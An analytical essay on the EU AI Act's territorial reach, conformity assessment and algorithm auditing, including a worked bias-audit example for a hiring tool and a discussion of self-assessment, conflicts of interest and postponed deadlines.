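Kazim and colleagues saw a major change in the draft's territorial scope, although the Council had not listed it as one. They quoted a recital under which the law would cover some systems even if nobody sold them, put them into service or used them in the Union. They wrote that the EU was "effectively removing jurisdictional questions" and so making the law global in practice. They also pointed to the new mention of importers and distributors, and to a requirement that providers disclose the geographical setting for which they intend a system.

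Almost all of this was already in the 2021 proposal. Its Article 2(1)(c), which the Council of the European Union (2021) reproduced when it asked governments for comments, covered providers and users in other countries "where the output produced by the system is used in the Union". The proposal also had duties for importers and distributors, and its definition of instructions for use mentioned the geographical setting. The Council changed an example in the recital so that it no longer required the system's effects to reach people in the Union. The reach that the 2022 paper described was real, but the paper attributed it to the wrong draft.

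"Global" is also too strong. The Act does not apply when a London firm's hiring tool ranks candidates for an employer in Manchester, but it does apply when the firm sends a ranking from the same tool, on the same London servers, to an employer in Dublin. The adopted Act keeps this rule but leaves one point unclear. Article 2 refers to output used in the Union, while the preamble refers to output *intended* for use there. The difference matters to a firm whose British client forwards a ranking to Dublin without telling the firm.

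The authors thought this reach was a political problem for the UK, whose government hoped to lead on AI standards. In their view, the UK would have to either follow the EU's rules or make British firms with any connection to EU markets meet both domestic and EU standards.

The choice is less stark than that, because the UK can still write different rules for its own market. A firm with no EU business can ignore EU law, but that law binds the London firm when it serves the Dublin employer, whatever the British government requires. The UK therefore can't spare exporters the cost of complying with the EU's rules. A firm that wants to sell one version of its hiring tool in both countries has to satisfy both sets of rules, so lighter British rules would save it little, and conflicting ones could force it to build two versions.

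## Audits, standards and compliance by firms, 2021 to 2026

A firm that provides a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the Act specifies when someone else must check the evidence. Kazim and colleagues covered this subject in a single entry in their 2022 summary, where they described two paragraphs of Article 6 in the Council's draft as a "significant introduction". Under these paragraphs, an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if EU product law already requires a third-party conformity assessment.

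Article 6(1) of the 2021 proposal already contained both conditions of the rule, and the Council only gave products and components separate paragraphs. Its redraft was slightly less clear. It made a component high-risk "if it is required to undergo" an outside assessment, but did not specify whether "it" meant the component or the whole product. In the 2021 proposal and the adopted Act, the test is whether the product must undergo the assessment.

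It is easy to read this rule backwards. An existing duty of outside assessment makes a system high-risk, but being high-risk does not create a duty of outside assessment. Software that helps doctors diagnose cancer needs an independent check under medical device law, so the AI Act treats it as high-risk. A medical app in the lowest risk class, which its maker may certify alone, does not become high-risk by this route. A hiring tool is high-risk because employment is on the Act's list, and its provider still assesses it alone. Article 43 of the adopted Act sets out who does the checking:

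| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices | The body that checks the product, which adds the AI requirements to its work |
| Biometric system on the high-risk list | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself |
| System in the other seven listed areas, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider |

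### The Act as an audit system

The 2022 paper referred readers to *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, by Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), for a longer analysis of conformity assessment. Mökander and colleagues argued that the proposal would create a Europe-wide system for auditing AI, "albeit in other words". They defined an audit broadly, as a structured process for checking whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations or norms. The entity can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, and the auditor can be an employee of the firm.

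On this definition, the Act requires two kinds of audit. The conformity assessment, done before sale, covers the system's purpose, its design and the firm's quality management. Post-market monitoring, done after sale, covers the system's effects and matters most for systems that keep learning. The provider of a hiring tool has to plan this monitoring before launch, because employers who use the tool hold much of the evidence about who it rejects.

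Mökander and colleagues were right that most providers would check their own systems, but they misread when a provider would need a notified body. That condition applied only to biometric identification, and it depended on whether the provider had applied harmonised standards. They thought it applied to any listed system if harmonised standards did not exist or the system complied only in part. They called this circular because a provider cannot know that a system complies before assessing it, but a provider does know whether it has applied the standards.

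Their other main complaint was that auditors need definite criteria to audit against. The proposal required training data to be "free of errors", which they considered unrealistic, and required providers to keep logs for an "appropriate" period without specifying who decides what is appropriate. The adopted Act improved both rules by requiring data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" and providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Auditors can easily check the six-month minimum, but the data rule, though more realistic, still doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable.

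### The audit method

Kazim's contribution to this subject is a method for carrying out audits. In 2021 he, Koshiyama and 18 co-authors released a preprint, "Towards algorithm auditing", and the journal *Royal Society Open Science* published a later version in 2024. Kazim also co-wrote two essays for OECD.AI, a policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI* (Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim, 2021) gave an early outline of the method, and *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) summarised the journal version.

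The method has four stages. In the development stage, the auditor documents the system's data, inputs, outputs and design choices. The assessment stage measures the system's risks, and the mitigation stage reduces them. The auditor may then measure the risks again. The last stage is assurance, a declaration that the system conforms to a given standard, practice or law. Koshiyama and colleagues recommend repeating audits periodically, especially after an update.

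The 2021 essay listed four risks, and the 2024 version has five:

- **bias**, when a system treats people or groups unfairly;
- **efficacy**, when it performs worse than its purpose requires, particularly on new data;
- **robustness**, when it fails because the data change or someone attacks it;
- **privacy**, when it leaks personal or critical data or lets someone reconstruct them;
- **explainability**, when its users or developers cannot understand it.

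Adding efficacy was an improvement, because a hiring tool that picks candidates at random could be unbiased, private, robust and easy to explain, but still be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants.

How much an auditor can find out depends on access. Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim distinguished seven levels, from "white-box" access, where the auditor sees every detail of the model, to "black-box" access, where the auditor can only observe it indirectly. More access allows more targeted repairs. They also warned that the risks interact, so a change that reduces bias may lower accuracy, and one that protects privacy may make bias harder to measure.

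### An audit of a hiring tool

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool on 600 past applications, 400 from men and 200 from women. These numbers are invented. The tool shortlists 120 of the men and 36 of the women:

selection rate for men = 120 / 400 = 30%

selection rate for women = 36 / 200 = 18%

ratio = 18% / 30% = 0.60

Women are thus 60% as likely as men to reach the shortlist. US regulators have, as a rule of thumb, treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign since the 1970s. EU discrimination law has no fixed threshold, but chance would rarely produce so wide a gap in a sample of this size.

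The auditor has white-box access and finds that the tool gives extra points for unbroken employment, which counts against women who have taken parental leave. The provider removes this factor and retrains the model. On the same applications, the tool now shortlists 108 men (27%) and 48 women (24%). The shortlist still has 156 people, but the ratio has risen to 0.89, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The auditor then has to check that the new shortlist still predicts who does well in the job, because the ratio does not measure efficacy. A careful auditor would also repeat the test on applications that were not used in the repair.

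The ratio also does not show how the provider achieved it. Another essay on OECD.AI, *The argument for holistic AI audits*, has the company's name in its title, but Kazim did not write it. The website's page of *Siddhant Chatterjee's publications* credits it to Chatterjee, Airlie Hilliard and Ayesha Gulley and dates it to 19 December 2023. Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley (2023) point out that an employer could leave a biased model alone and adjust the scores afterwards until the groups look balanced. An audit of outcomes would find nothing wrong, although US federal law forbids changing scores on the basis of protected characteristics. An audit of procedures alone can approve well-meant safeguards that do not work. They therefore recommend auditing both outcomes and procedures.

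Most of the audit's results can go into the file that the provider needs for its conformity assessment:

| Part of the audit | Requirement in the AI Act it helps with |
|---|---|
| Record of data and design choices | Technical documentation |
| Selection rates and the search for their cause | Data governance, including the examination of possible biases |
| Tests of efficacy and robustness | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
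| Explanations of the rankings | Instructions for employers and human oversight |
| Removal of the employment factor, and the second test | Risk management |
| Privacy tests | Cybersecurity in part, though data protection law matters more |

The provider still has to set up a quality management system, plan its post-market monitoring, sign an EU declaration of conformity and register the tool. An auditor can help with these tasks, but the provider remains legally responsible for them.

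Koshiyama and colleagues write that the assurance declared at the end of an audit holds only for the framework the auditor used and does not show that a system complies with every relevant law. The selection rates above might provide much of what a bias audit in New York requires, but they would cover only part of one requirement of the EU AI Act.

Their essay names two laws that have made algorithm audits compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The essay does not list the AI Act. That fits the Act's rules for hiring tools, whose providers need no independent auditor, but the Act does provide for audits by notified bodies when they are involved. The Act makes auditing compulsory for every high-risk system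 in the broad sense that Mökander and colleagues use, but for only some of them in the 2024 essay's narrower sense of an "independent evaluation".

### Advice to firms

Kazim hosted a webinar on the draft Act in 2023 with Minesh Tanna, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Holistic AI later published answers to questions from the audience. The answers are unsigned, so they are the company's advice rather than Kazim's own.

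The company told businesses to start early, first listing their AI systems and then identifying and reducing the risks. It said that until formal standards exist, voluntary frameworks can help a firm set up the risk management that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

The inventory is sensible because a firm's duties depend on each system's purpose and on the firm's role. An employer might list a hiring tool it licenses, a spam filter and a chatbot it built for customers. It would be a user of the hiring tool, would have no duties for the spam filter, and would have to make sure customers know the chatbot is a machine. Without the inventory, it might spend its compliance budget on the chatbot and overlook the hiring tool, which a department may have bought on its own.

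Unlike a harmonised standard, a voluntary framework gives a provider no legal presumption that it meets the Act's requirements. A firm that follows one may be better organised and have better records, but it still has to show an authority that its system meets each requirement.

Holistic AI also gave a misleading answer about conformity assessments. It told readers that AI systems need one, and that a firm could carry it out alone or with a partner such as Holistic AI. It advised firms to start early and invited them to book a demonstration. Only high-risk systems need an assessment, and hiring a consultant does not turn a provider's own assessment into one by a notified body.

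### Kazim's statements in 2025 and 2026

Kazim has since talked less about the Act's wording and more about the limits of compliance. In October 2025, he and the host of a podcast by the US law firm Wilson Sonsini discussed the concern that a focus on compliance can overshadow ethical practice, according to the firm's summary. Another podcast episode with him, *What if compliance in AI isn't enough?*, covered why companies should act responsibly even where the law is out of date.

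The company's newsletter (Holistic AI, 2026) summarises a May 2026 column in which Kazim argued that people tend to accept confident, fluent answers from AI and avoid the effort of challenging them, so their judgement weakens from lack of use. He wanted systems that enforce scrutiny instead of relying on people to be sceptical. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI output. A recruiter who approves every ranking within seconds, for example, is not exercising real oversight. The newsletter also connects Kazim's argument to "Guardian Agents" and promotes a product that runs scheduled checks and records the results as evidence of compliance with the AI Act and other frameworks.

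Kazim's clearest statement of his current view is about the most advanced AI, and appears in *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap*, a guest column for SiliconANGLE in September 2026. It responds to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to give independent evaluators employee-level access to AI laboratories, then agree on safety standards among laboratories in democratic countries, and finally reach international agreements. Kazim agreed with much of Amodei's diagnosis but doubted that competing companies and governments would restrain themselves. He compared the problem to the arms control treaties of 1972, writing that agreement was desirable but verification was "indispensable". Each superpower used satellites and other technology to check on the other.

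Kazim argues on economic grounds that independent verification is easier to combine with a competitive market than a slowdown is, because it only requires companies to reveal more, while a slowdown requires them to do less. This is plausible, although firms also resist disclosure when it exposes trade secrets or faults. If no one should take the word of a leading laboratory, it is hard to see why an authority should take the word of a company that sells hiring tools. The likely answer is that the stakes are lower and an outside check of every listed system would be expensive. That is a reason to choose carefully which systems are checked. Of the eight listed areas, the Act provides for outside checks only in biometrics, which leaves out credit scoring and hiring, where a biased system can also do serious harm.

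### Who checks, and who pays

Self-assessment is weak because providers have a financial reason to report favourable results. In the example above, a provider that found a ratio of 0.60 shortly before launch might test a different sample and report that result instead. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that internal auditing is insufficient and easily becomes "safety-washing", which means appearing safe without being safe.

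Mökander and colleagues give the case for internal checks: outside auditors often lack access to a firm's internal processes and so have little influence on design, while the firm's own staff can intervene early. Expertise in AI auditing was also scarce in 2021, and requiring outside assessment in every case could have caused long queues. The Act adds a deterrent, since firms can be fined for giving authorities misleading information. These are good reasons to require internal checks, but they do not show that such checks are enough, because staff who can repair a model early can also come under pressure to approve it. Mökander and colleagues suggested publishing more of the assessment, which would at least let outsiders look for suspicious choices without requiring a notified body to assess every product.

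Civil society has little part in any of this. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had noted that consumer groups cannot afford to take part in writing standards. The 2024 essay on algorithm auditing lists policymakers, regulators, developers, lawyers and researchers among its intended readers, but not trade unions, campaign groups or the people whom algorithms judge. An auditor can calculate selection rates without consulting these groups, but someone first has to decide which applicants to compare. A union might know that a hiring tool also rejects carers or people with long illnesses, which an auditor who compares only men and women would miss. Outside groups can do some testing themselves by sending in matched applications, a form of black-box audit, but they cannot see why the tool failed.

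The commercial objection applies most directly to Kazim, because his company sells what his papers recommend. Holistic AI lists Unilever, Michelin and the insurer Mapfre among the companies it has worked with. In a case study on the UK government's website, it offers audits that cover the same five risks and says they derive from academic research. Customers can choose to examine one risk or several, which is useful to a firm with a specific worry but also lets a customer whose tool is biased buy an audit of only its robustness. The 2022 paper states that its authors had no interests to declare, which did not help readers weigh the commercial objection.

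None of this makes the method wrong, and auditors know things about audits that academics may not. Firms also pay for their own financial audits, but EU law restricts the other services that auditors of listed companies can sell to them. The AI Act likewise bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence. A provider that assesses its own hiring tool can choose any auditor, including one that also sells it software. Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley write that auditors should be free from conflicts of interest, but the AI Act does nothing to ensure this for most high-risk systems. Manheim and colleagues go further and argue that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

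### Late standards and postponed duties

The Act's compliance system depends on harmonised standards, and these are late. CMS's *Governance, Standards & Ethics* notes that *prEN 18286*, on quality management, was the first draft standard for the Act to reach public consultation. Without harmonised standards, the provider of a hiring tool can still assess itself, but has to work out alone what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. The provider of a biometric system has to use a notified body if the Commission's substitute specifications are also unavailable.

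The Digital Omnibus, which gives both firms more time, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Gornitzky's *EU AI Omnibus Enters into Force* (2026) confirms that the duties for listed systems, including those used in employment, now apply from 2 December 2027. Deloitte says legislators expected the delay to leave enough time to finish the standards, but warns that slow progress so far makes this uncertain. If the standards are not ready, the Commission can issue its own specifications.

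The case for audits has also lost some legal support. The 2023 and 2024 essays on OECD.AI both cited the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages. Koshiyama and colleagues predicted that it would help create demand for insurance, with premiums based on a system's measured risks. They wrote as if the directive were already law, but it was only a proposal, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The EU's new product liability rules do cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for being turned down for a job. A provider of hiring tools therefore has less reason to fear lawsuits or pay for an audit than Koshiyama and colleagues expected.

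The postponement also weakens the advice to start early. Mökander and colleagues noticed in 2021 that the proposal exempted systems already in use unless their design or purpose changed significantly, and that it did not define "significant". The adopted Act has a similar exemption for older systems, with a deadline for those used by public authorities. A private employer's hiring tool that reaches the market before December 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. The exemption could discourage repairs, since a provider that finds a ratio of 0.60 in 2028 may hesitate to redesign the model if that would bring the whole tool under the Act.
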